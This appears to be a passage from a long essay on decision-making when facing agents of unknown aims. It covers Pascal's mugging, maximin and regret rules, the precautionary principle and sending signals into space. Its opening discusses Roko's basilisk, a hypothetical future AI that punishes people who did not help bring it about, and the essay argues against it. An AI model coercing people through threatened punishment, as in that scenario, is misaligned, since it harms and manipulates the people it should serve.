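By the time the AI exists, people have either given their money or not, so punishing them costs it *k* and gains it nothing. To get around this obvious objection, Roko relied on a less common kind of decision theory, which LessWrong illustrates with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a computer program that doesn't exist yet, but Alice already knows his code. If the code makes him punish her for leaving him no money, she has a reason to leave him some. Alice bases her decision on her prediction of what Bob will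 do, so Bob may have a reason to be the sort of program that punishes, even though his later behaviour can't cause her decision.

LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed one of these decision theories, but he rejected Roko's argument. He replied that Alice has to know Bob in great detail and that no human knows a future AI that well. If you lack that knowledge, the AI does better to let you expect the punishment but never carry it out. A threat that it carries out when people refuse is worth *qg* − (1 − *q*)*k* − *c* to it, while a bluff is worth *qg* − *c*. If you can't tell which you face, *q* is the same for both, so the bluff is better by (1 − *q*)*k*.

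Yudkowsky also recommended ignoring all blackmail but accepting trades that benefit both sides. He worried that another version of the idea might work, though, so he deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's users believed Roko's argument, but according to LessWrong most of them had rejected it.

A different reply is that rival punishers are equally possible. Two future AIs might be hostile to each other, and the second might punish you for helping the first. People who take the basilisk seriously answer that these possibilities aren't equally likely, because an AI has an obvious reason to want to exist and no equally obvious reason to punish people for helping another one. They may be right, and a small difference in probability would matter if the punishment were bad enough. But even then, if you can't tell which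 AI a donation makes more likely, you don't know which one it would please.

The two replies don't fit together well. One assumes we know enough about a future AI's aims to say it wouldn't waste resources on pointless punishment, while the other assumes we know nothing about its aims. Still, neither assumption gives you a reason to obey. You would need to believe that the AI punishes even when it gains nothing by it, and also know what conduct it wants. Roko assumed that the AI would be benevolent, which makes it especially hard to believe that it would punish for no gain.

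### Pascal's mugging

An agent may ask for very little while putting a great deal at stake, as in Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, each 3 the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far larger still.

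How sure can you be that he is lying? Yudkowsky had in mind a method that makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so twenty digits make it about a million times smaller. But a short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of lives at stake can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone should pay, but he feared that an AI that simply multiplied probabilities by payoffs would.

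*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), gives a version with a promise instead of a threat. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to reward Pascal by magic for handing over his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger could and would keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That makes the expected reward 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the day the money is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

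In the threat version, you wouldn't give up the five dollars under maximin, which compares options by their worst cases. The stranger might kill all those people even after you paid, so the worst case is the same either way, except that you would also have lost the five dollars. You would pay because you believe he is at least slightly more likely to spare them if you do. Paying looks cautious because you are giving up little to avoid a very large disaster, but this kind of caution requires you to have probabilities and to take even the smallest into account.

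*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that a policy of ignoring threats works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who doesn't threaten anyone. To resist Bostrom's mugger, you have to question the probability.

### Probabilities that fall as the stakes rise

Pascal's first mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the mugger's promise. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, but Pascal does so when he states his probability, and the mugger then only has to name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

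If Pascal waits, he can make his probability depend on the offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue this way, and its Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)). The expected value of the promise is then less than a millionth of a day of bliss, however large *x* is.

The mugger answers that for every promise of *x* days, his boss has 2 to the power *x* colleagues silently promising the same. Pascal doesn't know how large a promise to expect, so he has to add up the possibilities, and the total is now infinite. He can escape by choosing probabilities that fall even faster, but the mugger asks why he prefers them, and Pascal admits he only wants to keep his wallet.

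Robin Hanson has proposed a less arbitrary reason for the probability to fall as the number of lives grows. If one person's decision settles what happens to *N* people, only a few of those people could be in that position, so before you see any evidence, you should think your own chance of being there is about 1 in *N*. Multiplying that chance by the *N* lives at stake gives 1, whatever *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. One expected life for five dollars would still be an excellent bargain, but magic powers are also very improbable, and that is enough reason to refuse now that their improbability doesn't have to offset 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

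Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* describes a problem with this. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). You tell him that the chance you can help that many people is about one in a googolplex. He tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. If you meant what you said, you still have to refuse, because no evidence a human brain could take in would outweigh those odds. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. You have to reject them too, because they imply that our descendants could number a googolplex and that what we do now affects whether they ever live. Yudkowsky was dissatisfied with this, but he could think of no better starting point than probabilities that fall with both the complexity of a claim and the number of people you could affect if it were true.

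*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a firmer version, in which you are certain that a mugger who claims infinite powers is lying or mistaken. It calls this the most promising way to justify keeping your wallet, but concedes that even if you assign lower probabilities as the stakes rise, you can still end up taking some gambles that you are very unlikely to win.

### Whether opposite promises cancel

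In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. They call this the "many muggers" reply, after the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but countless others that nobody has mentioned favor refusing.

How closely do the two sides have to match? If *p* is the chance of the reward for paying and *p*′ the chance of an equal reward for refusing, Pascal should pay when

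10¹⁸ × (*p* − *p*′) > 1.

His *p* was one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. So refusing is better only if *p*′ is more than 99% of *p*. If the mugger promises a million times as much, refusing is better only if *p*′ is less than one part in 100 million below *p*. Yudkowsky made this point in his original post. He thought it was easy to argue that infinite payoffs cancel, but that when payoffs are enormous and finite, even a tiny difference in probability determines which choice is better.

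*p* and *p*′ may differ because the mugger has given his word, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that his offer is also evidence against him, because someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need Pascal's wallet. This is a good reason to lower the probability that he has such powers, but it doesn't show that *p* falls exactly to *p*′, and with stakes this large, even a small difference matters. They argue that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other, and accept that if he had such a reason, perhaps he should pay.

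They don't want to ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any moment, and he is less likely to do so if Pascal steps back. Stepping back creates no equal and opposite danger, so Pascal should do it. Similarly, they think the exhaust from one car journey is more likely to harm the world than to help it, even if only slightly. In both cases we know something about which choice is more dangerous.

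The mugger in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) relies on knowledge of this kind. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future, and from the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it, without claiming magic powers. It is harder to say that the possibilities he raises have exact opposites, though Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some do.

If the man in the alley is an ordinary swindler, he will never deliver anything, so *k* is zero and his trick is profitable whenever *qg* is greater than *c*. If a wallet is worth 10 to him and telling the story costs him 1, he needs only more than one listener in ten to believe it. Someone who always pays, because even the smallest chance of an enormous loss seems worth insuring against, will soon meet him again, and he can name a larger number each time. Always paying is then more dangerous than always refusing.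 We can say this about swindlers because we have long experience of them, which nobody has of beings who run the universe from outside.

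## What partial knowledge of the agent restores

People who face an unfamiliar agent usually know something about it, but not enough to name a single probability. You may have heard enough stories about judges to think they punish between a fifth and three fifths of the households that comply. That is more than you knew under symmetric ignorance, and it can be enough to break the tie between your options, though it does not necessarily make any of them safe.

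### Sets of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns hold 100 balls each, all red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn.

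No single probability can explain this. Whatever chance you give black in the second urn, either black or red has a chance of at least a half, so betting on that colour is at least as good as any bet on the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and value each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. If you put the chance of black between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on either colour in the second urn is worth $30 to you, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

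In general, if *C* is the set of probability distributions you consider, the value of option *a* is

min over *P* in *C* of [ sum over *t* of *P*(*t*) × *u*(*a*, *t*) ].

If *C* contains only one distribution, the rule is to maximize ordinary expected value. If *C* contains every distribution, one of them assigns probability 1 to the option's worst state, so the rule becomes maximin. In most real decisions, *C* contains more than one distribution but not all of them.

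Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that your choices fit this rule exactly when they satisfy five axioms, two of which are distinctive. Under uncertainty aversion, if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. For example, if a fair coin decides whether you bet on red or black in the second urn, you have a 50% chance of winning no matter what the urn holds, which raises the value of your bet from $30 to $50. Under certainty independence, if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a lottery mixes both with the same sure payoff.

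In the theorem, the set of distributions is derived from your choices, so it can't help you decide what to choose. For the judge, we need a second reading that Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible given what you know.

### Three rules and one decision

Suppose complying brings 10 if the judge is pleased and −10 if it punishes you. Leaving the valley puts you out of the judge's reach and brings 0. If *q* is the chance of punishment, complying has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*. You know only that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.6.

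| | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 6 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| **Leave** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule you would leave, since 0 is better than −2. Under minimax regret you would comply, because complying could turn out at most 2 worse than leaving, while leaving could turn out 6 worse than complying. Manski (2022) notes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that some statisticians call these rules Γ-maximin and Γ-minimax regret.

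A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Complying is better if *q* is below 0.5 and leaving is better if it is above, so you may do either. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) notes that maximality can leave some pairs of options unranked, and adds that the choice of rule depends on how much ambiguity you can tolerate. If you learned that *q* was at most 0.45, complying would be worth at least 1, and you would comply under all three rules.

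Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a medical decision with the same structure. A doctor can monitor a patient who may be ill, or give an aggressive treatment whose result is the same either way. If the doctor knows only a range for the chance of illness, the minimax-regret choice depends on the midpoint of the range. The midpoint for the judge is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so you comply. You would also comply if the range ran from 0 to 0.8, although the lowest expected value of complying would then be −6.

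A weakness of minimax regret, as we saw earlier, is that adding an option can change how you rank the others. Suppose you can also stay and ignore the demand, and you have no idea how the judge treats people who do. The chance of punishment for ignoring could be anything from 0 to 1, so ignoring could be worth anything from 10 to −10. The largest regrets are now 12 for complying, 10 for leaving and 16 for ignoring. You would therefore switch from complying to leaving because of an option you don't take.

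The worst-case rule is odd in a different way, because mixing the same bet into two options can reverse your preference between them. With the second urn, you would prefer a sure $40 to a bet on black, which is worth $30. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether you get what you chose or a bet on red. If you chose the bet on black, you have an even chance of $100 whatever the urn holds, which is worth $50. If you chose the $40, the result is worth only 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = $35, so you would now prefer the bet on black. Stoye (2011) finds that the independence axiom, which rules out such reversals, is what selects minimax regret over maximin.

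You could also compromise between caution and your best guess. *Certified Decisions* (2025) observes that someone who cares only about the worst case will always choose the safe action if there is enough ambiguity, then studies people who average the worst case with an ordinary expected value. If your best guess for *q* is 0.3, complying has an expected value of 4 under that guess and −2 in the worst case, so you would comply if you gave your guess more than a third of the weight.

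### An option outside the agent's reach

Leaving brings 0 under every agent type, so its expected value is 0 whatever probabilities you give them, and you don't need the range from 0.2 to 0.6 to work it out. If you can tolerate a payoff of 0, leaving is safe, and you can know this without estimating what the judge wants. The argument for the first claim fails here at its third line, the statement that for every option, some agent type punishes it as severely as any option could be punished.

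The range helps much less if you comply. It raises the lowest expected value from −10 to −2, but the lowest payoff is still −10. If you can tolerate a loss of at most 5, complying isn't safe. Reducing the chance of punishment to one in a thousand would improve its expected value but wouldn't make it safe, because you could still lose 10.

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of how sure you would have to be of an agent before giving up a safe option. You must cross a bridge by either crawling or sprinting. Crawling always gets you across but reduces your payoff by 20. Sprinting reduces it by only 1, but you fall if the bridge is of an adversarial type. Reaching the other side is worth 100, and falling is worth −1,000. If α is your probability that the bridge is benign, sprinting has an expected value of 1,100α − 1,001, and crawling has a value of 80. Sprinting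 is therefore better only if α is above about 0.983. In this example, the threshold stays the same however large a margin you allow for error in your beliefs.

To use an option like leaving or crawling, you have to know the limits of what the agent can do, which can be easier to find out than what it wants. A villager may know that the judge travels on foot and never crosses the river, but have no idea what it thinks of lamps. Leaving is impossible if the agent is a god who is everywhere.

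You may also be unsure where the agent's reach ends. Suppose there is a chance of up to 0.1 that the judge follows you out of the valley and punishes you as hard as it would at home. Leaving could now bring −10, so its worst payoff is no longer better than that of complying. But the lowest expected value of leaving is −1, which is still better than −2. The set of probabilities preserves a difference that you would lose by looking only at the worst payoffs.

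Leaving may also be bad in itself. If the judge certainly can't follow you to your cousin's but the walk there counts as −3, you would comply even under Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious rule, since −2 is better than −3. Under maximin you would still go to your cousin's, since −3 is better than −10.

### When it makes sense to assume the worst

In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich recounts an early objection by the economist Kenneth Arrow. One option gives you 100 or 0, depending on the state of the world, and another gives you 1 in either state. Under maximin, you choose the second. Arrow thought this unreasonable, because nature has no motive to keep the 100 from you. An unknown agent might have such a motive, so the objection is weaker here, but you would need some reason to think the agent has one.

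The best-known dispute about maximin concerns justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He argues that they should choose as if by maximin, and so favour the society whose worst-off members do best. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that they should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, which would lead them to favour the society with the highest average welfare.

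Harsanyi also argued that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you would take the New York job however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning you would never cross a street.

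Rawls had already accepted that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. He thought it reasonable only in situations with three features, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

- You have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- You care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees you.
- The other options could have outcomes that you could hardly accept.

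Flying to Chicago fails the first two tests, because airlines keep good records of crashes and you care a lot about the better job. Leaving the valley passes all three if your range for *q* comes from unreliable stories, a quiet life at your cousin's is all you want, and the judge's punishment would ruin you. In that case, you should leave. But if you badly need the judge's reward, or could easily bear its punishment, the case for leaving is much weaker, even though you know just as little about the judge.

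Under symmetric ignorance, every option has the same punishment as its worst outcome. If that punishment would ruin you, maximin doesn't guarantee you a minimum you could live with, so Rawls's conditions can't all hold. His argument for caution applies only if you have an option, such as leaving, whose worst outcome is tolerable.

Harsanyi's example poses a further difficulty for both defenders and critics of maximin, because the rule's advice depends on which disasters you choose to list. You might also be run over in New York. If the table includes that possibility, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin no longer favours staying.

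Sniedovich gives an example of this. A planner can buy one of five levels of protection for a public building. The table shows the total cost of each level, including any damage, in millions of dollars for five scenarios, from mildest to most severe.

| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| **Low** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| **Medium** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
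| **High** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| **Very high** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the planner wants the lowest worst-case cost, very high protection is the best choice, though it costs far more than the alternatives in every scenario but the last. If the fifth scenario is deleted, high protection becomes the best choice, with a worst case of 6. Medium is best if the fourth is also deleted, and low is best if the third is deleted as well. With only the mildest scenario left, the planner should buy nothing. Each time, the decision depends on the most severe disaster that somebody put on the list.

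Under minimax regret, low and medium protection tie, with a largest regret of 3 each, while very high protection has a largest regret of 12. The list of scenarios matters less here, but it still affects the result, because deleting the fifth scenario breaks the tie in favour of low protection.

Dominitz and Manski describe two ways to get the list of states wrong. If it is too short, you may reject an option as inferior when it would have been best in a state you left out, and if it is too long, you may keep options you had good reason to reject. They admit that telling people to make a realistic list is too vague to help much.

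### Payoffs within a known range

You may know roughly what each outcome could be worth to you but have no probabilities. Aghassi and Bertsimas model games of this kind by having players prepare for the worst payoffs in a known set. They call the players' strategies a robust-optimization equilibrium if each strategy gives its player the highest worst-case payoff given what the others do.

Suppose you are back at the lake and know that the stranger always does best by fishing south. If you go north, you will catch between one and five fish, and if you go south, two or three. An older solution, the ex post equilibrium, requires each player's strategy to be the best reply whatever the true payoffs are. This game has no ex post equilibrium, because north is better for you if it yields five fish and worse if it yields one. But it does have a robust equilibrium, in which you both fish south and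 you are guaranteed at least two fish.

*Robust game theory* proves that a robust equilibrium exists if the game is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded. The second condition may fail for an unknown agent, since its power to harm you may have no limit.

You also learn less from an equilibrium about a god or a stranger than about familiar opponents. Your equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other player's equilibrium strategy, which you may have no reason to expect an unknown agent to play. At the lake, you knew that the stranger would fish south. Without that knowledge, you would have to choose an option that guarantees you an acceptable outcome whatever the other player does.

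### Searching around an estimate

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option gives an unacceptable outcome. Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso have proposed it as a general standard for decisions without meaningful probabilities. You decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

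Suppose you estimate the chance of punishment, *q*, at 0.3 and need an expected value of at least 0. Complying meets this standard as long as *q* is no higher than 0.5, so your estimate can be too low by up to 0.2. This margin is the option's robustness. Leaving is more robust because it meets the standard whatever *q* is. But if you need an expected value of at least 2, leaving never achieves it, while complying does if *q* is no higher than 0.4. Complying is now the better choice, with a robustness of 0.1.

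One of Sniedovich's complaints about the theory, in his online *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), is that it takes the "good enough" outcome as given. In most decisions, setting this standard is the hard part, because the more you demand, the less robust your options become. As we have just seen, changing the standard can reverse the choice.

His main objection is that the theory examines only the area around the estimate. An option's robustness is the radius of the largest neighbourhood of the estimate in which the option is always good enough, so it ignores how the option performs beyond the nearest failure. For example, a plan that would fail only if *q* were between 0.35 and 0.36 has a robustness of 0.05 when the estimate is 0.3. It therefore ranks below complying, which has a robustness of 0.2 when 0 is good enough. Yet the plan works over 99% of the range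 from 0 to 1, while complying works over only half. If the estimate is poor and *q* is really 0.9, the plan succeeds and complying fails.

Sniedovich's objection is sound if the theory claims to find the option that works under the widest set of circumstances. The objection is weaker if you have a decent estimate and expect only small errors, as an engineer might with the strength of a steel beam. But you don't have a decent estimate for an agent that nobody has experienced.

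You could instead measure the share of all possibilities in which an option is good enough. Sniedovich describes a measure of this kind, and it would favour the plan with the narrow gap. But to compare shares, you have to decide how much each part of the range counts. If equal lengths count equally, you choose much as you would if every value of *q* were equally likely, which brings back the Laplace rule and its problems with counting.

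### Choosing among the options that are left

The range itself needs a justification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises researchers who make exact predictions from assumptions they can't defend, a habit Manski calls "incredible certitude". He would rather they report the range of answers that the evidence supports. He also knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If he is right, you can't narrow your range by assuming that the agent is simple, as some defenders of Pascal's wager did when they argued for a perfect God.

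An honestly stated range will often be wide enough that several options remain. Dominitz and Manski's earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), divides a decision under uncertainty into two steps. You first discard any option you know is dominated, then choose among the rest. One option is rarely best in every state, so the second step is usually necessary. In the judge's case, the first step eliminates neither complying nor leaving, and the rules give different answers at the second.

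All this assumes that the list of states is complete. Someone who is unaware of a possibility can't give it a probability or even list it with unknown payoffs. In their 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski mention economists Cogley and Sargent's study of how a central bank might have weighed three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of the theories didn't exist yet, so Cogley and Sargent gave each an initial probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski reply that for a bank at that time, both belonged under "none of the above".

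Dominitz and Manski suggest two changes to the usual table. The first gives each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, based on how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. You multiply the regrets in each state by its number and then apply minimax regret as before. Suppose the chance of punishment is 0.2 in one story and 0.6 in another. The regrets were 6 for leaving if the first story is right and 2 for complying if the second is. If the second story has full membership and the first has less than a third, the weighted regret of leaving falls below the 2 for complying, so leaving is the minimax-regret choice.

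The same trick doesn't work with maximin. If all your payoffs are positive and you give some state a membership of 0, every option scores 0 in that state, and this is its lowest score. All the options then tie because of a state you had ruled out.

The second change is to add a column for whatever you haven't thought of. You can't fill in its payoffs, but you may be able to put bounds on them. Suppose the column has a membership of *m*, and leaving would be better than complying by between 0 and 100 in the unlisted case. The weighted regret of complying could then be as high as 100*m*, while the weighted regret of leaving is still 6, so leaving is the better choice if *m* is above 0.06. Dominitz and Manski use a column like this to represent the precautionary principle, which favours the option less exposed to unpleasant surprises.

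The result assumes that the surprises would all count against complying. If leaving could also turn out worse by up to 100, its weighted regret could reach 100*m* too. With *m* above 0.06, the two options then have the same largest regret, and they tie as they did when you knew nothing about the judge. To break the tie, you need a reason to expect worse surprises from one option than from the other. You might have one if your cousin's family has lived across the valley for generations and nobody in your village has ever met the judge.

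## Whether doing nothing is the safe option

Doing nothing isn't always safe. In the table with five options, carrying on as usual could bring −10, as bad an outcome as any. But many people who wanted to be safe from the judge would do nothing and assume that nothing would then happen to them, rather than take the long walk to your cousin's and spend a night away from home. Environmental lawyers have a formal version of this assumption.

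### Better safe than sorry

Under the precautionary principle, we should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved that they will occur. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. On a strict reading, people who can't show that their activity is harmless shouldn't go ahead, which makes abstaining the default.

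The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form, which he considers a truism. He objects that the strong form forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries risks. A government that spends years testing a new drug protects patients if the drug is unsafe, but if the drug works, some people die waiting for it. If a government bans nuclear power, the country may burn more coal. When American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some water companies and that their customers would dig wells with even more arsenic in the water.

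Evacuation also carries risks. The Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people after the Chernobyl accident, and Sunstein thinks it is unclear whether this was justified on health grounds, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation can cause.

Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give advice because people consider only some of the risks, which makes doing nothing look safer than it is. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice the losses a new technology might cause and overlook its possible benefits. They also fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones kill more people, and they tend to believe that nature is benign.

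Sunstein's argument resembles the first claim, but it doesn't depend on ignorance. His regulators may know a good deal about coal and arsenic. They are stuck because they reject any option that might cause serious harm, and every option might. His remedy is to compare the risks on every side, which is possible with coal and nuclear power. If you knew nothing about a judge, you would find the same payoffs on both sides.

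### A catastrophe on each side

The philosopher Neil Manson connected this problem with Pascal's wager. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes his example of a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify precautions. Pascal's argument can be put in the same form, with belief as the precaution and hell as the catastrophe. The many-gods objection applies to both, since the precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

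The obvious way to fix the precautionary principle is to require some evidence of the threat. Hopster observes that scholars of the principle, who disagree about much else, seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence you require, the less often you can apply the principle to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. If you have no evidence about what the judge punishes, you can't apply it at all. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that the principle still leads to paralysis whenever the evidence that the precaution is dangerous meets the same standard.

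Some defenders reply that it is worse to do harm than to fail to prevent it. This may be partly why doing nothing is appealing, since whatever happens then doesn't seem to be your fault. Steel answers that a government acts when it passes a regulation, so it has done any harm the regulation causes. Here it is enough to answer that a judge who burns down dark houses will burn yours whether or not you are to blame.

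### Restricting the principle

Stephen Gardiner tries to defend the precautionary principle by restricting when it applies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he adopts Rawls's conditions for maximin and adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

In Steel's summary of the proposal, the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe and require very little sacrifice, while every alternative might lead to it. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Many decision rules that usually conflict with maximin would lead to the same choice here, so we learn little about what to do in harder cases.

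That is a fair complaint about Gardiner's proposal as a guide to environmental policy, where precautions are often expensive. But doing nothing would be safe under the conditions. Meeting them would require knowing that the agent leaves inactive people alone, which nobody in symmetric ignorance knows.

Steel's solution is to keep precautions in proportion to the threat, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* rules out using a version of the principle to justify a precaution that the same version recommends against. *Efficiency* requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that remain.

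One version of the precautionary principle is "restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe". Steel thinks climate change could be catastrophic, so this version supports restricting carbon emissions. A carbon tax would harm the economy, but the estimate Steel cites is a 1% to 3.5% reduction in world output by 2050. He doesn't consider that a catastrophe, so the same version gives no reason to reject the tax. Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks what makes something a catastrophe, and how we should compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves results that show how hard it is to state the principle so that it allows any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

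In the judge example, the rule "Avoid whatever might get your house burned down" fails the consistency test because it counts equally against lighting the lamp and leaving it unlit, so you can't use it to justify either. If you learned that the judge never does more than scold the owners of dark houses, the rule would consistently favor leaving the lamp unlit.

### When doing nothing has the best worst case

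The encyclopedia includes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which maximin selects doing nothing. A lake seems to be dying, and you can add iron acetate or leave it alone. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die anyway. A dead lake counts as −12, and the harm the iron would do to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

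| | Iron would save it | It recovers anyway | It dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, you do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of adding the iron (−17). Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. Under minimax regret, you add the iron. If you couldn't accept a dead lake, neither option would be safe, because the lake might die either way.

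In a later article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally bad for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive: when the worst case is bad and fairly likely, when the worst case is improbable but so bad that eliminating it may be worthwhile on ordinary expected-value calculations, when very bad outcomes are more probable than usual, and when nobody can assign probabilities at all.

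When the case for maximin rests on missing probabilities or unusually likely extremes, Sunstein hesitates to apply it if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. A new technology might bring a "miracle", an extraordinarily good result whose probability is low or unknown, and he suggests miracles may be the mirror image of worst cases. He had not settled the matter four years later, when he described the concluding paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

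### Silence or a message

There are possible disasters and miracles on both sides of the dispute over sending messages to other civilisations. In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to the arrival of Columbus in America, which turned out badly for the people already living there. The scientist and novelist David Brin, who has long opposed sending messages without wide consultation, signed a 2015 statement calling for a worldwide discussion first.

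Haqq-Misra reports the historical evidence behind such warnings, which is that technologically simpler societies have tended to collapse, at least culturally, on contact with modern civilisation. This is evidence about how humans treat each other, and much weaker evidence about how a species many light-years away would treat us.

Some people would rather wait until humanity is morally ready for contact. Haqq-Misra thinks this would take at least hundreds of years, and wonders why anyone who plans to wait that long to reply should listen now.

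Douglas Vakoch, a leading advocate of sending messages to other civilisations, argues that any civilisation we might contact would almost certainly be more advanced than ours, and so might no longer leak radio waves or bother to send us any. If so, we could listen forever and hear nothing, so he thinks that we, as the younger civilisation, should send the first message. Other optimists hope for advanced knowledge, or for an invitation to join a club of civilisations.

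These hopes suggest one way silence could be dangerous. Suppose another civilisation knows how to prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill us, but helps only those who ask. If we kept quiet, we would lose our chance of rescue. So silence could turn out worst, though this possibility alone doesn't make it the more dangerous choice.

### What our radio signals reveal

Many people think it is too late to hide. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, compare deliberate messages with the signals that escape from Earth anyway. The greatest distance at which a watcher could detect a signal is proportional to

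√(*PG* / *Bν*),

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* is its gain (how tightly the antenna concentrates the beam), *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the signal occupies) and *ν* is the frequency. A tightly focused signal in a narrow band therefore carries much further than a mobile phone network, even though the network uses more power in total. The distances below assume a watcher with a receiving array of one square kilometre.

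| Source | Detectable up to (light years) | Share of time switched on |
|---|---|---|
| **Arecibo radar, narrow band** | 200,000 | 1% |
| **Goldstone radar, narrow band** | 90,000 | 1% |
| **US Air Force PAVE PAWS radar** | 60,000 | 10% |
| **Evpatoria transmitter, narrow band** | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| **Carrier wave of one television station** | 50 | 100% |
| **Lone Signal message** | 1.5 | 10% |
| **Mobile phones and television, broadband** | 0.03 | 100% |

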